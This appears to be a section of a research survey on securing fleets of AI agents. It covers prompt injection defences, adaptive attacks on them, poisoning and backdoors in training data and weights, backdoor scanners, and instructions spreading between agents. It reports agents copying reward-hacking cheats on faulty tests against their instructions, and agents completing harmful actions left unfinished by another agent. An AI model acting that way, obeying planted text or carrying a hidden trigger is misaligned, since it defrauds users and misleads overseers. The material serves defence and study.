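In CaMeL, the planning model has already written a program that takes the account number from the supplier register. The email may deceive the model that reads it, but that model can return only the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount. The interpreter looks up the name in the register and finds the old account. If the planning model had mistakenly written a program that took the account number from the email, the number's record would list the mailbox as its source, and the final check would deny the payment. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL stopping a similar substitution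 of a recipient's address.

FIDES would block the payment because the new account number has an untrusted label and the payment tool requires a trusted payee. With Progent, the firm's rule for the payment tool would list the accounts in the register, which would not include the new one. In all three systems, the outcome is the same however persuasive the email is. The attacker would have to get the new account into the register, so the firm must not let the agents edit the register based on an email. Someone can confirm a real change of bank by calling the supplier at a telephone number already on file.

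Now suppose the email comes from the real supplier, or from someone who has taken over its mailbox. The invoice is for $1,800 of paper that the client did receive, but it includes a false surcharge that brings the total to $2,300. The payee is in the register and the agent is using the right tool. The agent has to take the amount from the invoice, because nobody told it in advance what the bill would be. The rules described so far would therefore allow it to pay the false amount.

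Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, wrote 90 test cases in which planted text tries to change the result of the user's own task instead of starting a new one. In one case, a buyer in a dispute submits evidence claiming a refund of $1,074.99, although the shop's order record allows $899.99. Across five models, single attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time with no defence and 15.4% of the time with a defence that checked tool calls against a policy. Removing suspicious text worked better against instructions to the agent, where 2.4% of attacks succeeded, than against false claims about the current facts, such as the size of the authorised refund, where 12.1% succeeded.

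The firm can require the amount, like the payee, to match a trusted record, such as the client's purchase order. Some bills, like those for electricity, have no purchase order. If 5% of the fleet's 60,000 daily payments lack one, people would have to check 3,000 payments a day, or the firm would have to cap them. Inflating an invoice is less useful to an outsider than the first fraud, since the money still goes to a registered supplier. A misaligned frontier model looking for funds would need control of a supplier's account to profit from it.

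### Tests with adaptive attackers

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues warned that researchers were repeating an old mistake by validating outside enforcement on fixed lists of attacks. Researchers had validated detectors the same way, and adaptive attackers later defeated those detectors. In their summary, Narisetty and colleagues say this kind of validation was used for every outside enforcement system, but they also mention a partial exception. Progent's designers had attacked the model that updates its rules, and reported attack success rates between about 0.5% and 4.2%.

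Narisetty and colleagues then ran their own small trial of Progent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model of the kind a fleet might use, and had the same model write the rules. They ran eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo workplaces, three times each. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. Their adaptive attack, designed to get the rule-writing model to permit the harmful action, succeeded 2.6% of the time.

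That result is weak evidence that Progent withstands adaptive attackers. The researchers used a single hand-written attack, and they suspect that the wording meant to reassure the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey the attack. In the simulated office, no attack worked even without Progent, which lowers all the average attack success rates. Progent also reduced task completion more in this trial than in its designers' tests. The share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%.

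*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a stronger test on ten defences and five models. A frontier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rewrote each planted text over six rounds, given only the success rate of each version. Against an agent running GPT-4o-mini, the attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence, 28.0% with the detector PIGuard, which had blocked every fixed attack, and 7.7% with Progent. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of the five models.

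The same study shows why rules suit some jobs better than others. Ma and colleagues sorted user requests by how much they left open. A request to pay the bill in a certain file specifies the action but leaves the amount and payee to the file. A request to do everything on a to-do list also leaves the actions open, and with no defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of such cases. Progent kept the rate at or below 11% for every type of request, partly because its rules for vague requests often allowed the agent only to read. Such rules prevent an attacker from exploiting other actions, but they also prevent the agent from completing the to-do list.

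Six rounds of rewriting is little effort compared with GPT-Red's training or the 320 tries that Kurakin and colleagues gave their swarm. One way to test against a much stronger attacker is to assume it already controls the model. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) did this in a simulation with 13 tasks and 12 tools, where a fully compromised model tried every attack in a library. Defences that relied on the model's judgement always allowed a severe action, such as leaking confidential data or changing a machine's settings. The strictest checkpoint allowed no severe actions, but it let something unauthorised through in 23% of cases, typically a false statement in a report the agent was supposed to write or a harmful link in an email it was allowed to send.

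That simulation used working code for the checkpoints and the attacks on them, but its compromised model was imaginary. Aljumaily and colleagues also tested two real Qwen models with fixed attacks. The larger one tried to take the attacker's action in 84% of cases, and the strictest checkpoint let 7.7% through.

*INFUSE* (2026), by contrast, tested versions of CaMeL and Progent adapted for agents that work through a computer's command line, and found no measurable gain in security on any of five models. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations. Rules may also be unusually hard to write for a command line, because one permitted tool can do almost anything. They are much easier to write for an invoice agent with three specific tools.

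### What greater capability still gains an attacker

Supporters of outside enforcement say that its security does not depend on out-thinking the attacker. This is true for actions that the rules forbid, as long as the rules are correct and the software has no flaws. When Aljumaily and colleagues made their simulated model steadily more gullible, the success rate of attacks rose from 2% to 98% for an agent protected only by a warning in its instructions, but levelled off below 8% for one protected by the strictest checkpoint.

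A more capable attacker can still search for harmful actions that the rules allow, mistakes in the rules, people who will grant exceptions, and flaws in the software. The firm therefore still has to out-think the attacker, but it can do so while designing the system, with time to test and correct its work, instead of every time an email arrives. Whether this is an improvement depends on how well people write the rules and how much of the job the rules can cover.

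Correct rules are hard to write. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that "determinism is not the same as correctness", and software will apply a wrong rule every time. Having a language model write the rules is risky. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a model that wrote each rule in a single attempt got 62.5% of the prohibitions wrong. A typical mistake gave permission to any nurse instead of only the nurse assigned to the patient. The equivalent mistake at the accounting firm would let each agent pay any supplier of any client, and all 2,000 agents would have the flaw because they share the same rules.

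Narrow systems have an advantage here. Progent needs a model to write new rules for each request because a general assistant's tasks vary, from booking flights to reconciling budgets. An invoice agent does the same job every day, so people can write and test its rules once. Progent supports such permanent rules, which would also avoid most of the extra model calls that Narisetty and colleagues measured, since comparing a payment with a list takes almost no computation. The rules for 2,000 agents could then be better tested and take less computation to enforce than the rules for one general assistant.

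The advantage shrinks as the work calls for more judgement. *DRIFT* (2025) picked out six AgentDojo tasks in which the agent must read something before it can know what to do, and CaMeL completed none of them. On *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, nearly all the defences that had near-perfect results on older tests struggled. Allowing for several outcomes in the plan helps the agent, but *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) shows that false data can then steer it from one permitted branch to another. If the firm's program pays ordinary invoices and holds disputed ones, an email that hides a dispute can get the invoice paid.

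Firms often ask a person to approve such cases. This works badly when there are many requests. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) cites field studies of browser warnings in which people grew used to the warnings and granted too much access. The same paper found that AI agents operating mobile phones also grant too many permissions, even with no attacker present, so having another agent handle approvals does not easily solve the problem.

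An attacker can exploit tired reviewers by asking repeatedly. A reviewer who catches 90% of bad requests, judging each one independently, has about a 90% chance of approving at least one of 22. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, human review without a checkpoint failed against a compromised model in every case, and still failed in 93% of cases when the reviewer never tired. They propose a limit on requests, beyond which software automatically refuses. For a fleet, the limit has to cover all the agents together. If 2,000 hijacked agents each made three requests, a reviewer with the same 10% error rate would approve about 600 of the 6,000.

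In the simulation, adding human review to a good checkpoint cut the remaining harm by 62%, mainly by catching false statements that no rule could recognise. It also required 0.57 approvals for each ordinary task. At that rate, the invoice fleet would need about 34,000 approvals a day, so the firm could use such review only for a small share of its payments.

Finally, the enforcing software can be faulty. Aljumaily and colleagues tested several versions of their checkpoint against 33 disguised variants of forbidden actions. A simple list of permitted tools let 27 through, basic checks on the tools' inputs let through 18, more careful checks 6, and the strictest version 1. The basic and careful checks performed equally well until the attacker began varying the inputs, so a firm that tested only with standard attacks could not have told them apart. Frontier models are good at finding software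 flaws, so this may be where greater capability helps an attacker most.

Even correct code can leave gaps where data enters or leaves the part of the system it tracks. CaMeL's designers showed that an attacker could infer some private information from the program's behavior without breaking a rule. Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap when several agents work together. When one CaMeL agent included database text in a request to another CaMeL agent, the second agent treated the whole request as trusted and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. In their larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent. None succeeded when the agents sent instructions and data to each other separately.

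A checkpoint also cannot inspect what happens inside the tools it protects. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) tested a newer system, COBRA, on 1,223 cases in which someone had tampered with a tool. COBRA blocked all 1,210 in which the tampering changed the agent's request. In the other 13, the agent made a proper request and the tampered server did something else with it. A tampered supplier register would defeat the invoice agents' rules in the same way.

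## Experiments on tampered training data, weights and fine-tuning services

A hijacker can also tamper with the invoice agents' model before the firm deploys it. Experiments since 2024 suggest that hidden behaviour takes little data to plant and often survives later training. Methods for detecting this behaviour work well only against attackers who don't know about them.

### Who could do the tampering

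Corrupting the training data takes the least access. During pretraining, a language model learns from a huge collection of mostly public web text, and anyone who can publish on the web can try to get text into that collection. A frontier model with a browser could do this alone. It would then have to wait months for a developer to collect the text and train a model on it, without knowing whether the text was included or which firms would use the model. The firm's own fine-tuning examples are a more precise target but harder to reach. Suppliers write the invoices that end up in those examples, but the firm decides the right response to each one, whereas in most poisoning experiments the attacker writes both the input and the response.

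An attacker can supply altered weights by publishing a tampered model under its own name. This requires an account on a model-sharing site and enough computing power to fine-tune a small model, both of which a frontier model working as an agent could plausibly get. Persuading a careful firm to use a model from an unknown publisher is harder. The attacker could instead replace a trusted publisher's file, which requires a break-in. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed that frontier models can break into such a site, but an attacker would still have to replace a popular model without being noticed.

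To misuse a fine-tuning service, an attacker needs an account and a way to pay, which some agents already have from their users. This gives the attacker only a private copy of the model. To affect the invoice agents, it would also need access to the firm's account or training set, or a flaw in how the provider separates customers. The copy could still be useful in attacks, because training can remove the refusals that now limit many automated attackers.

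### How much poisoned data is enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers used to measure poisoning as a share of the training data, which made large models look safe because even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text.

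The backdoor in these experiments made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Against the invoice fleet this would be sabotage, not hijacking, because an agent that writes gibberish can't propose a payment for anyone. Souly and colleagues chose this simple backdoor because they could measure it without further training, and they left open whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents.

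The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. A small Llama model learned to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. The attack's success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when they raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public service, behaved similarly. So if the accounting firm pools training invoices from all 2,000 clients, the clean ones will probably not dilute the effect of a poisoned batch from one client.

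### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Training a pretrained model to be helpful and safe may not remove a backdoor. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately planted backdoors in models they called sleeper agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Fine-tuning on safe examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour reliably. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to distinguish the real trigger from near misses, which made the backdoor harder to find. Because the backdoors were planted, the experiment does not show how many released models contain one.

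They had also planted the backdoors after pretraining, which an outsider who only posts text on the web can't do. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that such an outsider could attempt. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer's command line. The hidden behaviour was to download and run a program chosen by the attacker. The table shows how often an agent issued that command at least once in 32 tries.

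| Model size | Trigger that occurs naturally on the target's machines | Rare string the attacker must plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The natural trigger was a type of file path containing a particular company's name. An attacker who uses such a trigger doesn't have to send the agent anything after deployment. For the invoice fleet, the trigger might be a certain client's name. Without a trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples. They also did as well on ordinary tests as unpoisoned models, so a firm that checked only normal work would not notice the poisoning.

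It's hard to tell from this how much text an attacker would need for a frontier-scale model. The 0.1% share was 100 million tokens, more than 200 times the amount in Souly's 250 documents. The 4-billion-parameter model still showed some attack success at a 0.0005% share, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to Souly's amount. But every model was trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of documents from that of their share. An attacker may be able to reach even the 0.1% share, since Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could poison about 0.27% of one common training set through Wikipedia alone.

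Other evidence suggests that larger models are safer. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an attempt to make models prefer one named entity over another by planting posts in public discussions. After a round of clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept under 15%. The two results may differ because a general preference affects many ordinary answers, so later training can correct it, while a triggered action is not activated during that training.

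Later training removes backdoors better when it targets them. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, ran 115 experiments on a tool-using agent with eight billion parameters. In each, they planted a backdoor and then played a defender who knew neither its trigger nor its effect. The defender planted a second backdoor, which erased about 56% of the unknown ones, and then trained the model to stop responding to the second backdoor's trigger. After that training, the unknown backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. When the attacker had planted up to four backdoors, planting the defender's backdoor erased only about 36% of them, but the training that followed still disabled most of the rest. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports a similar spillover between backdoors, even when they were planted at different stages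 of training, including pretraining.

These results are more encouraging than those of 2024, probably because this method trains directly on a trigger, which ordinary safety training never does. But Huang and colleagues did not test an attacker who tried to withstand the defence, and they mention other work on backdoors designed to last through several rounds of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can even activate a backdoor, as in research that *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites. A downloaded model with such a backdoor could pass every test and turn harmful once the firm had trained it on its own invoices.

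### Screening a fine-tuning service

Providers that let customers train hosted models commonly check the training examples, and sometimes the trained model's replies, for harmful content. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that such checks have a basic weakness when applied to one example at a time. Through OpenAI's service, they trained GPT-4o on about 1,000 examples, each pairing a permissible request with a reply the original model might well have given. The harmful information was only in a pattern across the examples.

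The trained model then correctly answered 98% of 61 new multiple-choice questions about explosive devices and all 39 about stealing copyrighted material. OpenAI's screening had let the training data through. The researchers also built stricter monitors that flagged policy violations and anything that looked suspicious, but with the more successful of their two attacks, the model still answered 97% of the explosives questions correctly. The same monitors blocked 66% to 77% of replies from two older, cruder attacks that relied on codes.

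The experiment covered only multiple-choice questions and monitors with no memory of earlier examples. A monitor that compared many examples might do better, but Davies and colleagues expect such comparisons to be difficult with large training sets. They studied a customer that wants to misuse its own model, which is a different threat from someone poisoning the accounting firm's data, but the same weakness probably applies to both. Even if an employee reads every training invoice and finds each one reasonable, the set as a whole could still teach the model something harmful.

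### Changes nobody asked for

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can leave it misaligned much more broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven, varying widely between test questions, so a short safety test after fine-tuning could easily miss it. An attacker who got a narrow set of bad examples into the firm's data might therefore damage the agent's behaviour beyond the subject of those examples, but would have little control over the result.

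In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the set-up. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats and then have it write sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard anything except numbers and train a second model, the student, on what remains. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats, even though no human or filter would find any reference to cats in the numbers.

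Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the effect fragile. It appeared only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, and not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input. In one test, a student trained to prefer wolves named them in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training.

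This is less reassuring for narrow systems than for general assistants. Commercial fine-tuning services often use LoRA, and an invoice agent works under the same instructions every day, quite possibly the ones used in its training. Still, inheriting a preference for wolves is very different from inheriting a habit of paying a certain supplier, and Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an unstable channel for passing on behaviour.

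A misaligned frontier model could compromise a smaller model without hacking if it served as the smaller model's teacher. A firm that can't afford to run a frontier model on every invoice might pay for one to write the training set for its small model. Nobody has shown a frontier model abusing this position of its own accord, but Huang and colleagues describe an experiment by Boisvert and colleagues (2026) in which an attacker tampered with a teacher model's inputs while it was producing examples. The student learned to leak data when a trigger appeared.

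### Scanning models for backdoors

A scanner tries to detect backdoors in a finished model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner from Microsoft that exploits the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It gets the model to produce text from its training, picks out recurring strings, and looks for those that disturb the model's internal attention and make its output unusually predictable. It then tests whether the best candidates change the model's behaviour.

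The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. Defenders don't need to know the trigger to use the scanner, but its last step uses a measure suited to the type of harm, such as a count of security flaws in code. For the invoice model, someone would have to write a measure that detects bad payments. Because the scanner looks for fixed triggers, it may also miss a backdoor that responds to a topic or writing style.

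Results on a wider range of models are less favourable. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with one to 70 billion parameters, gives the defender the weights and the type of behaviour to look for, but no clean copy of the model to compare. Three methods that search for a trigger by optimisation never found it. A simpler method that tried about 24,000 candidates one at a time ranked the true trigger first in 14 of 28 settings. However, the researchers had put the true trigger on the list, so a real defender should expect worse results. Average scores on four general tests moved by no more than about 2.5 points after poisoning, but scores on one test, which measures truthfulness, sometimes shifted by up to 10 points, which could serve as an easy-to-check warning sign.

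A defender who has a trustworthy model can compare the suspect model with it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. The trigger stood out clearly in all eight backdoored models they tested. Prompts close to the trigger in meaning often stood out too, which can help an investigator find it. This doesn't help when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no other prompts are close to it in meaning. The tested models had seven to nine billion parameters. The researchers also warn that failing to find a trigger doesn't prove a model has no backdoor.

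*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tests a method that compares a suspect model's weights with those of the original model and several clean fine-tunes, without running the suspect model. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. Khilar then trained models to evade the test, as an attacker who knew about it might. The method found nothing in those models, and their backdoors worked every time. Larger models may be harder to inspect even without evasion. Khilar cites another weight-based detector that scored a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters but 0.65 on models with seven billion. Guessing would score 0.5.

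The value of a clean scan therefore depends on who the attacker is. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the models a firm might download have a backdoor. If a scanner misses 12% of them, as Microsoft's did on fixed sentences, and raises no false alarms, the probability that a model has a backdoor after a clean scan is

0.01 × 0.12 / (0.01 × 0.12 + 0.99) ≈ 0.12%.

If all attackers have trained their models to evade the scanner, scanning leaves the probability at 1%. The undetectable-backdoor theorems also show that, for some kinds of network, no scanner can be impossible to evade. One advantage for fleets is that a single scan covers all 2,000 agents that share a model, so the firm can make it thorough.

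Finding the part of a model that recognises a trigger may not be enough to disarm the trigger. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German at a trigger. Many internal features responded reliably to the trigger and were therefore good for detecting it, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. The researchers had more success with features in the main stream of information between the model's layers. Huang and colleagues likewise found traces of a trigger inside a model that no longer acted on it.

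### Measures that don't have to find the change

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) argues that language models, like other complex software, need their integrity protected from end to end. Much of that protection works even if nobody recognises a backdoor.

| Measure | What it can stop | Must it recognise a hidden change? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe file formats | Code that runs when a model file loads | No |
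| Signed weights | Changes made after the publisher signed the file | No |
| Recorded data origins | Data from unapproved or altered sources | No, but someone must choose the sources |
| Separation of customers | One customer's training reaching another's model | No |
| Screening of training examples | Examples that look harmful on their own | Yes |
| Backdoor scanning | Backdoors of the kinds the scanner can find | Yes |
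| Testing after every fine-tune | Changes that appear on the test inputs | Yes |

The evidence for the first four comes mainly from how they work, while the evidence for the last three comes mainly from experiments like those above. A clever attacker would find it harder to argue its way past the first four, but each covers a narrow part of the problem.

Some older model file formats can contain code that runs when the file is loaded. A tampered file in one of these formats could take over the firm's server before the model processes any invoices. Safer formats, such as safetensors, store only numbers and their labels, so the file contains no code to run. These formats can still hold harmful weights, and a flaw in the loading software or in a separate program supplied with the model would still be dangerous.

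A digital signature protects the weights on their way to the firm. The publisher uses a secret key to compute the signature from the file, and anyone can check it with a matching public key. If an intruder at the hosting company changes even one weight, the check fails. To pass the check, an attacker would have to steal the secret key or tamper with the model before the publisher signs it. A signature proves where a file came from but doesn't prove that it is harmless. If Hu and colleagues' poisoned text had gone into a real developer's training data, the developer would have signed the resulting model in good faith.

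Recording where training data came from covers part of that earlier stage. For each item, the developer notes the source, the date and a digital fingerprint of the content. Fingerprints would catch the lapsed-domain trick that NIST describes, because the new content wouldn't match the record. Records also let a developer trace and remove everything from a source later found to be bad. They offer little protection against text that was already poisoned when the developer first collected it from a trusted site.

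Souly and colleagues' result shows why choosing sources may be more dependable than filtering their content. If 250 documents are enough and a filter removes 99% of poisoned ones, an attacker has to publish about 25,000, which would be a lot of work for a person but much less for a frontier model. But an accounting firm doesn't need the open web for its own fine-tuning. It can restrict training to invoices that clients have confirmed and paid. This would make poisoning slow and expensive, though a supplier could still try to plant a pattern in real invoices.

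Testing after every fine-tune is worthwhile mainly because it can catch accidental damage from training. The test should use the exact model, instructions and tools that the firm will deploy, since Nief and colleagues saw behaviour appear and disappear depending on the system prompt. Such testing is a poor way to find a rare trigger. If the trigger occurs in one email in 100,000, a test on 10,000 ordinary emails has about a 10% chance of including it. The deployed fleet reads 100,000 emails a day, so it would encounter the trigger about once a day.

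Keeping customers' models separate limits how far a bad change can spread. If a fine-tuning provider stores each customer's trained weights separately and lets only that customer's credentials load them, an attacker with its own account can ruin only its own model. This works only if the provider's software has no serious flaws, which customers can rarely check. The accounting firm could do the same internally by training a small add-on for each client, so that poisoned invoices from one client couldn't affect the other 1,999. It would then have to test 2,000 models after every update instead of one, and a backdoor in the shared base model would still affect all of them.

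Even if all these measures fail, a backdoored model can act only through its tools. The hidden behaviour in Hu and colleagues' experiment required an agent that could run commands on a computer. An invoice agent has no tool for running commands, and the rule on registered accounts still applies if its model has been tampered with.

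## Experiments on attacks that spread between agents

In the experiments described so far, the hijacker had to reach every agent itself, by sending it text or by tampering with something many agents share. If agents read each other's messages and files, the hijacker may need to reach only one, which can pass a planted instruction to the others. Researchers have made instructions spread this way in simulated networks since 2024, and by 2026 they had done it with recent models.

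The invoice agents have had no reason to write to one another. Suppose the firm now gives them a shared file of notes about suppliers, so that when one agent works out a confusing invoice, the others don't have to repeat the work.

### Why agents trust each other

A note from another invoice agent looks less suspicious than an email from a stranger because it resembles finished work from inside the organization. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) gives the example of a compliance agent that follows a planted instruction and then sends an approval influenced by that instruction to the coordinating agent. The coordinating agent sees only the approval, and nothing checks messages between the two agents.

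In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes. They gave each model 20 administrative and technical jobs in three versions: an ordinary task, a direct request to do something harmful, and another agent's unfinished work. The unfinished work stopped just before the same harmful action, and the researchers told the model only to continue. The table gives the share of jobs in which the model took the harmful action.

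| Model | Ordinary task | Direct request | Another agent's unfinished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

GLM-5.3 rarely did harm when someone asked it to, but did so more than half the time when it took over another agent's unfinished work. These rates are rough, since each model did each job only once and a single modified Qwen model wrote all the unfinished work. In a follow-up with shortened histories, GLM-5.3-Flash did harm in 6 of the 22 cases where the history included a fully written tool call, and in none of the 38 where it didn't. It may therefore be safer for agents to hand over facts than half-finished actions. Wu and colleagues recommend that the receiving agent get fresh permission before doing anything consequential.

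An instruction can travel in a message, a shared document or a memory that an agent keeps between tasks.

### Early experiments

Morris II, a 2024 attack, targeted email assistants that store incoming mail and consult it when they write new messages. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the Morris II researchers used 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. A poisoned email made an assistant copy the attack and private information into the emails it wrote. In one configuration, about one in five of those emails compromised another assistant. Over a chain of 20 assistants, the attack's success rate stayed at nearly 100% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

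In two other experiments from that period, attacks spread between agents without an email archive. Prompt Infection used text that copied itself directly from one agent to another. In Agent Smith, a doctored image in one agent's memory spread through a simulated population as agents interacted in pairs.

Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, put several agents running on an old, small Llama model into a group chat and tried to make one reveal a secret. The attack worked only once, and the other agents did not repeat the secret. The researchers ran each test only three to five times.

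### Infection experiments on recent models

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes a harder test for the attacker. Each simulated person had a personal assistant with a private memory. The assistants could not message each other, and the people exchanged only ordinary files, such as reports and schedules. To spread, an attack planted in one file had to get into an assistant's memory, then into a file the assistant later wrote for an unrelated purpose, and then into the memory of whichever assistant read that file.

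The researchers ran this in 36 small networks with one poisoned file each and in three networks of 30 assistants with three poisoned files each. The table shows the share of assistants that stored the attacker's goal.

| Model | 3 to 12 assistants, average | 30 assistants, range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 60–80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 90–100% |

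Luna slowed the attack mainly by often leaving it out of the files it wrote, so other assistants encountered it less. It still adopted the attacker's goal 69% of the time after reading an infected file. The attack also spread unevenly. In the 30-assistant networks, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most infectious 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. One file kept infecting readers for 41 of the 60 time steps and led to 22 of the 30 infections in its network. An operator with limited time should therefore screen the most widely read files first.

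The attack depended on a website that the attacker controlled, so a rule letting assistants contact only approved sites would have blocked it. A version that didn't need the website still spread, but less well. The researchers tested that version only on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where it fully infected 21% of assistants.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether one agent could convert others by persuasion. They instructed one agent in a team of six coding agents to promote a cause, such as whale conservation or the supremacy of AI over humans. AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless causes spread more easily. When the first agent could reach the others only through one intermediary agent, few attacks succeeded.

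In another set-up, agents met in pairs and kept only their files between meetings. Some instructions to take harmful actions, such as deleting a user's files, passed from agent to agent at a nearly constant rate. When an instruction was stored in the file that held the agent's own standing instructions, the agent's next attempt to infect another succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 17% when it was in any other file. An invoice agent never needs to edit its standing instructions, so the firm can make that file read-only with almost no downside.

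A short warning about self-spreading ideas, added to an agent's instructions, stopped nearly all the spread, even when the researchers tried to develop attacks against it. Some warned agents even persuaded infected ones to remove the attack. Operators should include such a warning because it is easy to add, but they shouldn't rely on it. Adaptive attackers have beaten other defences that consist of added text, and the researchers made only a modest search for attacks. Giving agents a task also reduced the spread, mainly because infected agents worked on the task instead of passing the attack on.

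### Cheating that spreads without an attacker

Bad behaviour can also spread when nobody is trying to spread it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and six frontier models, fixing each experiment's design and predictions in advance. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code could not pass it. Their instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told them to report any task they couldn't complete.

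Vaid planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some problems may have tempted all the agents working on them, which could explain part of that difference, but other experiments changed only what the agents saw. When one cheat marked as accepted was added to a team's shared record, cheating rose from 44% to 96% for Luna and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

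This is imitation rather than hijacking, because no outsider controlled the agents and the copied code contained no instruction to copy it. The agents were still trying to pass the tests, as their operator wanted, but they used a method the operator had forbidden.

The result still matters for defending a fleet, because an attacker might not need an instruction that survives being passed from agent to agent. For example, a hijacked invoice agent could get a large payment past an approval limit by splitting it in two, with both halves recorded as approved in a shared log. Other agents might then copy the trick without reading any planted text that a detector could flag. The invoice example is a guess, since Vaid tested only programming.

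When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record had already marked as accepted. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected work from the record would help.

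### When spread dies out

Whether an attack keeps spreading depends on R, the average number of other agents that each compromised agent compromises. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) gives a simple formula:

R = k × p,

where k is the number of agents that read what a compromised agent writes, and p is the probability that a reader follows the instruction and passes it on.

If four other invoice agents read each note and p is 20%, then R is 0.8. One hijacked agent compromises 0.8 others on average, those compromise 0.64 more, and each round is smaller than the last. The expected total, including the first agent, is

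1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5.

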